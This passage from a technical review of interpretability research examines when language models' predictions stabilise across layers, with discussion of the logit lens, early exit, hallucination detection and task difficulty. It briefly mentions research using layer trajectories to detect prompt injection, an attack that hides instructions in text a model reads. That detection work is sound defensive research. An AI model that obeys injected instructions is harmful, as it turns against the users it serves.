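Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report any of these comparisons. The second comparison would not be hard to set up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of which components are responsible for a model's behaviour, divides Pythia's vocabulary into frequency bands and draws the tokens for each test from a single band. The most frequent tokens in a band are about 3.5 times as common as the least frequent. The paper does not measure settling depth.

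The closest thing to such a control is Riccio and Maturo's study of human reading. They used the tuned lens on ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models to follow the surprisal of each word, which is the negative log of its probability, through the layers. Their "resolution depth" is the average position of the changes, weighted by their size:

$$D = \frac{\sum_l v_l\,|s_l - s_{l-1}|}{\sum_l |s_l - s_{l-1}|}$$

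Here $s_l$ is the word's surprisal after layer $l$, and $v_l$ is the midpoint between layers $l-1$ and $l$, as a fraction of the model's depth. In a four-layer model, a word whose surprisal runs 10, 4, 4, 4, 3 from the embedding to the output has a $D$ of 0.23. A second word, with surprisal 10, 10, 9, 4, 3, has a $D$ of 0.63. Its surprisal starts and ends at the same values as the first word's but stays high for more layers.

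Riccio and Maturo then compared early-resolving and late-resolving words with about the same final surprisal. The late words were more frequent in 65 of 80 combinations of model and text collection, and in 60 they were more often function words. This is the reverse of the pattern Gupta and colleagues found, but the difference was small, with function words making up a median of 55% of the late words and 50% of the early ones. In one collection, "the" was among the most common words in both groups, so the same word can resolve early in one place and late in another.

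The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because resolution depth and settling depth measure different things. The matching also selects unusual cases of "the", which is usually easy to predict. When it is as surprising as a typical noun, it probably appears where the context didn't favour it. But the reversal shows that the link between frequency and early settling depends on what else the comparison holds constant.

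The study also compared resolution depth with a measure of difficulty from outside the model, the time people took to read each word. People read late-resolving words, and the words right after them, more slowly, even after Riccio and Maturo controlled for word frequency, word length, final surprisal, the uncertainty of the model's prediction and other factors. The effect was tiny, as resolution depth improved predictions of reading times only about 2% as much as surprisal did. The gain also varied between text collections, and its average across them was not clearly different from zero. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, which suggests that it depends on when the prediction changes.

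They tried two measures of settling in place of resolution depth. One was prediction depth, the layer from which the top token stays the same. The other was the layer after which a word's surprisal stays within 10% of its range from the final value. With frequency held constant, neither improved the prediction of reading times, an outside standard of difficulty. This counts against settling depth as a measure of difficulty, but not conclusively, because words that people read slowly needn't be hard for a language model.

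## Settling depth, confidence and correctness

A prediction that ends with a high probability tends to rank first from an early layer, partly for arithmetic reasons. Settling depth may therefore repeat information already in the final probabilities, in which case it is no more useful than the model's output for judging whether an answer is right.

### Why a growing lead ties depth to confidence

Suppose two words compete, and the eventual winner starts $d$ logits behind. If every layer adds $r$ to its score relative to the rival's, its lead after layer $l$ is $rl - d$. It draws level at $s = d/r$, and after all $L$ layers its lead is

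$$rL - d = r(L - s)$$

The final lead is the gain per layer times the number of layers left after the winner draws level. A larger gain makes $s$ smaller and the final lead larger.

In a hypothetical ten-layer model, the token that eventually wins starts one logit behind its only rival. If it gains 0.6 logits on the rival per layer, it leads from layer 2, passes 70% probability at layer 4 and finishes at 99.3%. If it gains 0.3 per layer, it leads from layer 4, passes 70% at layer 7 and finishes at 88.1%. The prediction that settles earlier is also more confident, although the calculation includes no measure of difficulty.

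Real leads don't grow in a straight line, but Lu and colleagues give a mathematical argument that they grow on average. Their margin compares a few top tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. They assume that each later layer pushes this margin up by at least $\mu$ on average, to a first approximation. Allowing for curvature leaves a net gain of $\gamma = \mu - \beta R^2/2$, where $R$ limits the size of an update and $\beta$ limits how fast the margin's slope can change. If $\gamma$ is positive, the probability that the margin, averaged over an answer of $T$ tokens, fails to rise from one layer to the next is at most

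$$\exp\left(-\frac{T\gamma^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

where $b$ limits how far single tokens stray from the average. The bound is useful for long answers but says little about one token. The assumption that the layers push towards the top tokens also supplies most of the conclusion. In the eight models they tested, average confidence did rise through the later layers.

### When the settling rule reverses the link

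The link holds for settling rules based on the top word or a fixed probability threshold, but it can reverse for a rule based on divergence from the final distribution. The table shows two predictions in a three-layer model, with probabilities for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" in that order and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) in bits.

| After layer | Unsure prediction | JSD from final | Confident prediction | JSD from final |
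|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.0001 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 |

By the top-word rule, the unsure prediction settles at layer 3, because the top word changes from "moon" to "sofa" to "mat", and the confident prediction settles at layer 1. With a JSD threshold of 0.1, the unsure prediction instead settles at layer 1, because two almost even distributions are close to each other, and the confident prediction settles at layer 3.

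A looser threshold can count a prediction as settled too early. Suppose the first layer were certain of "moon". Its JSD from the unsure final distribution would be only 0.46 bits, which is below the threshold of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues use, so the prediction would count as settled at layer 1. Any other distribution over only these three words would also fall within the threshold.

With a full vocabulary, an early layer can favour words that aren't among the final candidates, so an uncertain prediction can settle late by JSD too. For example, after "My sister's name is", the first layer might favour "the" and the comma, which is far from a final distribution spread over names. The correlation between depth and confidence therefore depends on the settling rule and on which words the early layers favour, and it may not have the same sign in different studies. The same caution applies to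 Chen and colleagues' share of late-settling tokens, which relies on a JSD rule.

### Early exit as a practical test

Early exit stops a model at an intermediate layer if the prediction there is confident, on the assumption that a confident prediction has settled and the remaining layers would not change it. The best-known version for text generation is CALM, from Schuster, Fisch and colleagues' *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022). They built it on T5, a Google model that uses one stack of layers to read the input and another, with eight layers in their version, to write the output.

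Schuster and colleagues compared three signals for deciding when to stop:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities at the current layer
- the cosine similarity between the current vector and the previous layer's
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top word matches the final one

When the model stops early on one token, the attention sublayers for later tokens still need that token's vectors from the skipped layers. CALM copies the last computed vector into those layers. To measure the effect of copying, the paper uses an oracle that is given the full model's top word and stops at the first layer that predicts it. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 layers per token. Its score for overlap with reference summaries was 38.24, against 38.32 for the full model, so the copying did almost no damage.

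Without an oracle, someone has to choose how strong the signal must be. CALM calibrates this threshold on sample prompts. The user sets a tolerance $\delta$ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text. CALM then tests thresholds from strict to lenient. If the average difference on $n$ prompts is $\hat{E}$, a simple version of the test computes

$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

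and accepts the threshold if $p$ is at most 0.05. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives $p$ = 0.007 and passes, while 0.07 gives 0.17 and fails. CALM stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 95% probability, the result then stays within the tolerance for new prompts of the same kind.

With a tolerance of 0.25, CALM used the following average numbers of layers per token, each followed by the speedup for the whole model.

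| Stopping signal | News summaries | English to French | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 2.62 (2.57×) | 1.76 (2.83×) | 1.03 (1.88×) |
| Similarity of vectors | 7.97 (1.01×) | 2.84 (1.55×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Trained classifier | 4.51 (2.04×) | 2.97 (2.00×) | 1.37 (1.11×) |

The probability gap saved the most layers on all three tasks, so confidence at an intermediate layer was a good sign that its prediction would match the final layer's. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits* (2024) later found that entropy best separated correct from incorrect early predictions and tended to work better in larger models.

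But Schuster and colleagues trained every layer of CALM's decoder to predict the next word, with more weight on the later layers. Standard training doesn't directly optimise the early layers' predictions.

### Early exit on newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested open models released from 2023 to 2025 without retraining them. They also used an oracle, which applies the model's output head to an intermediate vector and stops if the resulting logits are similar enough to the final ones. For each model, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most five percentage points. The tasks were the exam-style test MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

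| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Skipping 4.69% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32, means skipping one and a half layers per token. CALM's oracle skipped about 81%. The two tests differ in more important ways than their use of exam questions and news summaries, so the gap can't show that exam questions are that much harder. An untrained readout misses predictions that the intermediate vector holds in another form. Similarity across all the logits is also a stricter condition than agreement on the top word.

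Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models offer fewer chances to stop early. The comparison within the Llama family supports this, but GPT-OSS-20B is one of the newest models in the table and skipped the most. It is also larger than most of the others, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models generally suit early exit better.

Their results on training are more relevant to settling depth. In early training checkpoints of Pythia 12B, similarity to the final layer rose almost linearly from layer to layer. By the end of training, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose near the output. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also came to resemble its final output at a later layer than the base version did. Training can therefore delay settling even when the text is the same. The similarity between each layer's vector and the final one also varied relatively little between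 inputs, which suggests that much of the pattern across layers depends on the model rather than on the token.

Retraining still makes early exit worthwhile for some tasks. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) compared its method with LayerSkip, an earlier method that adapts the model for early exit, using two Llama 3 models on three sentiment datasets. With an allowed accuracy loss of 2%, the newer method was faster on two datasets and LayerSkip was faster on the third. However, sentiment classification has far fewer possible outputs than open-ended text generation.

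A confident early prediction can also be an error that more layers would correct. *LEV* (2026) studies models that make decisions by running the same layers repeatedly. In its 2.6-billion-parameter model, a stopping rule based on top probability ended the computation after one pass for 89 to 96% of questions, and 77 to 95% of those answers were right, depending on the test set. On the worst set, nearly a quarter of the answers accepted after one pass were confident errors.

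The paper scores signals by AUROC, the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's confidence, measured as its top probability after one pass, tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83. But it barely predicted which wrong answers more passes would fix, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.61.

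### When the middle layers are right and the output is wrong

Most early-exit research uses the final layer's prediction as the standard for judging earlier layers. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) instead compared each layer's prediction with the true answer, and found cases where the later layers made predictions worse.

The researchers gave eleven models classification tasks with up to 40 solved examples in the prompt. In the misleading version, the examples were consistently mislabelled, so positive reviews might all be labelled "negative" and vice versa. They then applied the logit lens at every layer. In two-label tasks, they counted a label as chosen when its probability was above its own median for the dataset, which removes a constant preference for one label.

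Accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers, then diverged sharply at a point called the critical layer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After the critical layer, accuracy rose if the examples were true and fell if they were false. With false examples, stopping GPT-J at layer 16 was more accurate than running the full model on all but one dataset, and stopping Llama 2 7B at layer 19 was more accurate on all fourteen main datasets.

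To find the cause, Halawi and colleagues set parts of the later layers to zero. These are GPT-J's average accuracies.

| Parts of the layers after 16 set to zero | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Removing the attention heads recovered almost all the lost accuracy, and removing the MLPs recovered very little. Some of the late heads attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their false labels. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, cut the accuracy gap between true and false prompts by 38.9% on average. The effect was smaller in the other two models with published averages. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

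"Overthinking" is a debatable name for this. If every positive review in a prompt is labelled "negative", the most likely continuation is the same swapped label, and training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation. The later layers may therefore be working as they should. The experiment does show that a good answer to the ordinary question can be favoured in the middle layers but not in the final prediction. Settling depth doesn't show whether this has happened, just as it didn't show the suppressed letter count.

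Belrose and colleagues extended the result to more models. They also used prediction trajectories to detect prompt injection, often with near-perfect accuracy. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. *TRACE* (2026) scores every candidate answer at every layer with the logit lens, then uses how those scores change to try to correct the final choice. The readout has no extra parameters.

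### Confident errors

The errors that Halawi and colleagues studied arose in late layers because the prompt misled the model. Other errors settle early, as when the image networks classified birds against a blue sky as airplanes. Fine-tuning can make a language model settle earlier but become less accurate. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on example answers and found that its confidence on contest mathematics rose at earlier layers than before. Its accuracy fell from 52% to 24% on easier mathematics and from 91% to 73% on easy programming tasks. They call this "blind confidence" and suggest that the model had learned to skip a necessary period of uncertainty.

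Qwen2.5-7B did not fit the pattern. After fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, the paper's measure of effort per token rose, but accuracy fell. The model had also begun to write much shorter answers without explanations, so the lost accuracy may come from the missing written steps rather than from changes across the layers.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared confident right answers with wrong answers that the model repeated in at least five samples. With the logit lens, both kinds settled at or after 85% of the model's depth, and their trajectories overlapped. Before that point, the readings were spread over many words and matched the final answer less than 25% of the time. Because both groups were confident, this is close to a test of settling depth with confidence held constant, and depth didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If early settling were a general sign of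 error, the wrong answers should have settled first. However, the logit lens tends to place settling too late, so the comparison could have missed a difference in earlier layers.

### Whether the trajectory adds to the final probabilities

The decisive test is whether the trajectory across layers predicts correctness better than the final probabilities alone. Every trajectory ends at the final distribution, so a detector that uses all the layers already includes the model's final confidence among its inputs. A fair comparison would train one classifier on the final top probability, margin and entropy, and another on those plus settling depth, then test both on answers the model itself wrote.

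*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes close in some respects. At each layer, it applies the logit lens to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and records only the entropy of each reading. It then trains a classifier on these entropies to distinguish supported answers from hallucinated ones, meaning false or unsupported answers. The paper tests three models on four sets of questions. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3 8B, and the last two columns use a simple linear classifier.

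| Question set | Perplexity of the answer | Output entropy | Residual entropy at all layers | All three entropies at all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.587 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.873 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.647 | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.881 |
| HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.872 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA | 0.709 | 0.593 | 0.839 | 0.870 |

With a small neural network as the classifier, the three entropies scored 0.81 to 0.94 across all models and question sets. Perplexity scored 0.53 to 0.75, and output entropy scored 0.59 to 0.74.

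The gap is large, but two features of the design exaggerate it. First, perplexity and output entropy are single numbers used without training, whereas the trajectory classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples. A classifier trained on several measures from the final layer would be a stronger baseline. Second, Yang and colleagues gave the model ready-made answers and recorded its internal readings, so they didn't test whether the classifier detects errors in answers the model writes itself. The classifier could also pick up regularities in how the false answers were written.

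They also gave the same kind of classifier the JSD between each layer and the final layer, which is the quantity used to calculate settling depth. This classifier scored 0.76 to 0.89 on the four question sets, compared with 0.89 to 0.94 for the one using entropies. Adding the JSD to the entropies changed the average score by less than 0.001. The JSD classifier did worst on HaluEval, where the intermediate layers had already converged on the final prediction whether the answer was right or wrong.

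The comparison by Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, has a better-matched baseline and uses the model's own answers. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether six models' answers to trivia and MMLU questions were correct. The features were the entropy at each layer, the rank and probability of the word the model produced, and whether that word was among the most likely candidates. The forests' AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU.

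The most important features on the trivia questions were the entropy and the answer's probability at the final layer, which measure ordinary confidence. But when Liu and colleagues trained one classifier on only the final layer and another on all the earlier layers, the second did better in all six models. This is the best evidence that the trajectory holds information beyond final-layer confidence, but it is confounded because the earlier layers supply many times more features and the second-to-last layer's reading can be nearly the same as the output.

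Two further results cast doubt on whether the extra information concerns settling. On the trivia questions, classifiers using only an early layer did about as well as those using only a later one, although early readings often differ greatly from the final prediction. Neither the tuned lens nor the logit lens was consistently better, but if the classifiers depended on when the answer emerged, the tuned lens should have helped because it is more accurate. The classifiers may instead have learned to recognise kinds of questions that the models usually get wrong.

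Classifiers can also use the internal vectors directly, without a lens. *HalluTracer* (2026) averages the scores of classifiers at every layer, on the grounds that choosing a single layer discards evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found little gain from using an earlier layer instead of the final one. In twelve comparisons of the final layer with either the middle of the network or the three-quarter point, only one difference was distinguishable from zero, a gain of 0.024 in AUROC for the middle.

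For long answers, changes between reasoning steps may be more informative than changes between layers. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) predicted whether a model's final answer would be correct while the model was still working towards it. Predictions from logit-lens features at step boundaries, including entropy and top probability, reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.852 for predictions from the change in the internal vector from one step to the next.

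A stable internal state may also reflect the model's decision to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal state just after it had answered. The classifiers predicted whether the model would stand by its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Partial η², a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, reached 0.49 for the decision to commit but levelled off at about 0.06 for correctness.

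## Whether harder tasks use more layers

Some tokens settle later than others within the same text, but this doesn't show whether harder tasks use more layers. Csordás and colleagues expected problems with more dependent steps to use more layers, but did not find this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Some later studies agree and others don't, partly because researchers mean different things by "using" a layer.

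### What the later layers do

To find out which layers build on which, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. They ran a text normally, then ran it again with layer $s$ passing its input on unchanged. For every later layer $l$, they measured how much its contribution to the residual stream changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

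The barred vectors come from the second run. A value of zero means that layer $l$ adds the same vector with or without layer $s$. The paper takes the largest value over all positions in ten school mathematics problems, so that even a layer that rarely matters would show an effect.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' contributions much more than skipping one in the second half. Skipping a second-half layer still changed the final probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one, so the second-half layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another. In another test, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a second-half layer made almost no difference in this test, except for a few layers at the very top.

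At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the logit-lens readings and the final output started to fall, and the top five tokens in the readings started to overlap with the final top five. The number of layers before this change is the model's effective depth, since the remaining layers appear only to refine the output.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads a similar computation over more layers, though they tested only this pair. Unlike the other models they examined, Qwen 3 32B had early layers that hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and it began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40.

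### A causal depth score

To compare problems of different difficulty, Csordás and colleagues condensed the skipping results into one number. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ at earlier positions on the computation at later ones, the depth score is the average layer number weighted by that effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, and the same effects in the opposite order give a score of 3. If harder problems relied more on later layers, their scores should be higher.

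The researchers computed the score for 20 problems at each MATH difficulty level and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several linked facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. Tests on single prompts gave similar results. When the researchers replaced a token's vector with an uninformative average, every token in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and the numbers in later steps did not matter in deeper layers than those in earlier steps. Qwen models used more of their layers, but how many they used still did not seem to depend on the problem.

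Twenty examples per level could miss a small trend. A more basic limitation is that the score counts only effects on later positions. If a model uses extra layers to predict the current token, and later tokens don't depend on that work, the score stays the same. So the result is good evidence that harder problems don't make later tokens rely on deeper layers at earlier positions, but weaker evidence about how many layers a single hard prediction takes.

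Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic behaved differently. Csordás and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 244 million parameters and MoEUT, a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. They report that these models used more depth for later steps of a calculation. They judged this by eye from four examples and acknowledge that an automatic measure would be better.

The number of layers used also depended on what a model was trained to predict. A standard transformer trained to predict both questions and answers left the second half of its layers unused, as the large models did. One trained to predict only the answers used significantly more layers. The researchers suggest that it no longer had to use capacity on the unpredictable wording of questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic had little effect except at the last one or two tokens before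 the answer, so how a model uses its layers may be hard to change after its original training.

### Effective depth on three datasets

Hu and colleagues compared twelve Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME24 (an American high-school mathematics contest). The twelve included versions that DeepSeek had trained on the long written reasoning of its R1 model.

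Besides the two lens rules, half the maximum KL divergence and a top-five overlap above 0.3, they used a rule that needs no lens. It measures the cosine similarity between what a layer adds to the residual stream and the stream itself. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something, and a positive value that it is strengthening what is already there. Under this rule, effective depth is the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive.

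For the 28-layer 7B instruction-tuned model, the KL rule gave layer 25 and the overlap rule gave layer 26 on all three datasets. The cosine rule gave layers 17, 20 and 18. Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays largely the same as tasks get harder. The R1-trained versions showed no significant increase either, which suggests that they reason better because they write out more steps rather than because they use more layers per token.

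The results are less uniform when the changes in all twelve models are counted by direction. Each cell shows how many models had a later, equal or earlier effective depth on the harder dataset.

| Rule | GSM8K compared with HellaSwag | AIME24 compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 7 later, 3 equal, 2 earlier | 3 later, 5 equal, 4 earlier |
| Half the maximum KL | 3 later, 4 equal, 5 earlier | 8 later, 4 equal, 0 earlier |
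| Top-five overlap | 0 later, 9 equal, 3 earlier | 2 later, 9 equal, 1 earlier |

The comparison between the two mathematics sets is fairer because their texts are more alike. By the KL rule, the contest problems had a later effective depth than the school problems in eight models and an earlier one in none. One of the eight is the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the implausible reading of layer 1 on GSM8K. In the other seven, the difference was only one or two layers.

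So there may be a small shift, even though the results are described as "largely consistent". But it barely appears under the overlap rule, and the twelve models are not independent, since many share a base model. The KL rule also depends on the highest divergence at any layer, which can vary between datasets for reasons unrelated to when predictions settle. These figures make a large effect of difficulty unlikely, but the measures are too unstable to detect a small one reliably.

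### One decision layer for easy and hard questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of averaging over long answers, because the model only has to produce one letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked the four option letters at every layer with the logit lens. If $\bar r_l$ is the average rank at layer $l$ of the letter that the model finally chooses, the Hard Decision Layer is the one with the steepest improvement:

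$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_l\,(\bar r_{l-1} - \bar r_l)$$

They used 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the decision layer, followed by the model's final accuracy.

| Model | Layers | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 (86%) | 25 (72%) | 25 (61%) | 25 (41%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 18 (80%) | 18 (74%) | 18 (59%) | 23 (32%) |
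| Granite 3.3 2B | 40 | 32 (72%) | 32 (67%) | 32 (47%) | 33 (41%) |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 20 (76%) | 20 (62%) | 20 (49%) | 20 (37%) |

Accuracy falls by half or nearly half from the easiest dataset to the hardest, but the decision layer hardly moves. The two exceptions are Llama and Granite, whose decision layers are later on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test and the hardest of the four. This is what we would expect if difficulty mattered, but Granite's decision layer moved by only one layer. Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA was 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and after fine-tuning its decision layer on that dataset was 18 again.

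An average can change steeply at one layer even if not every question settles there. In Llama, the letter the model finally chose still had an average rank of 1.42 to 1.97 at the decision layer, so many questions settled later. Qwen's change was much sharper. The chosen letter's average rank was 2.2 to 2.5 at layer 24, where random ordering would give 2.5, and 1.01 to 1.09 at layer 25. Nearly all questions therefore settled at about the same layer, including those from SuperGPQA, most of which Qwen got wrong.

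Qwen probably works out the answer in earlier layers, or at earlier positions in the text, and makes the corresponding letter readable at layer 25. It seems unlikely that everyday facts and graduate-level science would both take exactly 25 layers to work out. The results for other labels fit this explanation. With the options labelled 1 to 4, accuracy on QASC was 73% at layer 25 and 75% at the final layer. With Roman numerals, it was 57% at layer 25 and 77% at the final layer. The questions were the same, so the extra delay came from the labels.

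Using three or five options instead of four did not change the decision layer in Qwen or Llama. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also checked the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens of Qwen's written solutions to school mathematics problems. The top token again stabilised at around layer 25, but the pattern was less clear, and they describe this check as preliminary.

### HyperLens

Lu and colleagues argue that the logit lens is too coarse to show a difference between easy and hard tasks. Their HyperLens passes an intermediate vector through the model's last $m$ layers before decoding it:

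$$p_l^{(m)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(f_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ f_{L-m}(h_l))\,W_U\big)$$

Here $f_k$ is a complete layer, including its residual connection. Setting $m$ to 0 gives the logit lens, and setting it to 1 gives nostalgebraist's workaround for GPT-Neo. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B with $m = 5$, a vector taken after layer 10 skips layers 11 to 23 and goes through the last five.

Lu and colleagues use these readings to compute the area between the confidence curve and certainty. They call this the refinement area and treat it as a measure of "cognitive effort". It is smaller when the model becomes confident sooner.

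They paired an easy and a hard dataset in each of four domains.

| Domain | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH levels 1 and 2 | AIME contests, 2023 to 2025 |
| Programming | CoNaLa | APPS |
| Logic | RuleTaker | ZebraLogic |
| General questions | ARC-Easy | GPQA |

For Qwen2.5-7B with $m = 5$, the area was 1.78 on CoNaLa, which asks for short Python snippets, and 3.05 on APPS, which poses full programming problems. Across eight models, four domains and two settings of $m$ per model, the hard dataset had a larger area than the easy one in almost all of the 64 comparisons (the paper gives the number as 32). The gap was widest in mathematics and programming and often negligible in the other two domains.

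One of the two settings was always $m = 0$. For the other, Lu and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 5 and kept the value that gave the largest difference between easy and hard tasks. Choosing the largest of three noisy results exaggerates the difference. If there were no true difference and the three results had independent errors, the largest would still average 0.85 standard errors above zero. The paper's claim that HyperLens separates the datasets better than the logit lens, with a maximum difference of 2.0 compared with 1.1, therefore rests on an unequal comparison. The finding that hard tasks usually have a larger area is more reliable, because it also held at $m = 0$, which was fixed.

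A more serious problem is that the paired datasets differ in more than difficulty. The area is an average over all the tokens in an answer, so it depends on what kinds of token the answer contains. Suppose routine tokens have an area of 1 and tokens that carry the solution have an area of 5, whatever the task. An answer with 80% routine tokens then averages 1.8, and one with 50% averages 3.0. These averages are nearly the same as those for CoNaLa and APPS, although no token has become harder.

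Lu and colleagues attribute the rise in Qwen2.5-7B's area after fine-tuning to the model no longer writing filler words. If they are right, moving to a dataset whose answers contain fewer filler words can also raise the area.

Skipping layers also makes the readings harder to interpret. Layer 24 normally receives the output of layer 23, and a vector from layer 10 may look very different. The resulting confidence may depend as much on how the last layers handle unfamiliar input as on the progress the model had made by layer 10. A HyperLens reading with $m$ above 0 is in effect a layer-removal experiment, since it measures how confident the model would be without a whole block of its layers.

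Removing layers harms mathematics more than factual recall. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a single critical layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia questions were 10 to 30%. Low confidence after skipping layers could therefore mean that a task depends on those layers. That would be evidence about layer use, which is different from evidence that a prediction settles late in the complete model.

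One of the paper's observations agrees with the studies that found a fixed depth. For a given model and $m$, confidence began to climb at about the same layer on every dataset, though it then rose faster on some datasets than on others.

### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a test that avoids several of these problems. Each prompt is a story that lists family relationships and ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with a single token, such as "daughter". Difficulty is the number of relationships the model must combine, from 2 to 10, while the vocabulary and form of the stories stay the same. There were 100 stories for each number of relationships.

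In most of the smaller models, logit-lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for shorter stories. This is the most direct evidence that the answer becomes readable at a later layer when a task is harder. But the difference could also reflect final accuracy, because a rise to 90% is noticeable at an earlier layer than a rise to 20%, even if both start at the same layer. Longer stories also contain more text as well as more steps, so the effect may not come from the steps alone.

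To see when the model combines the relationships, Curth and colleagues used activation patching. They changed one word in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then, as the model processed the changed story, they inserted a vector from the original story at one position and layer. If patching the changed word restores the original answer, later positions have not yet received all the relevant information from that word. If patching the last position restores it, the information has already arrived there.

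In longer stories, pretrained models generally passed information on from the changed word at earlier layers. On average, the information also reached the last position at an earlier layer, but this did not hold up in stories with more varied relationships. These models seem to use more layers on longer stories by starting earlier rather than finishing later. Settling depth records only the layer at which the prediction stabilises, so it would miss an earlier start.

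The logit lens and patching results disagreed more after fine-tuning on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models either by changing all the weights or with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, in this case only in the attention sublayers. According to the logit lens, the LoRA models solved short and long stories at similar depths. But patching showed that they started combining information earlier and finished later when the story was longer. The lens readings alone would suggest that these models don't adapt their use of layers to the task.

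In the fully fine-tuned models, correct answers appeared at later layers for longer stories by both methods. These models also lost their general ability to model language. GPT-2 Large's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15.6 to more than 1,000. A model that has to handle all kinds of text may not be able to devote so many layers to one task, which would help explain why pretrained models show a weaker effect. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on, whereas the LoRA models did not.

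### Needing a layer and reading an answer

The LoRA models show how the conflicting results can both be true. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in layers 5 to 8 and a hard one in layers 5 to 18, and in both cases converts the answer into a readable form at layer 25. A lens would show both predictions settling at layer 25, but skipping layer 15 would spoil only the hard answer. The hard problem therefore causally depends on more layers, although its settling depth is the same.

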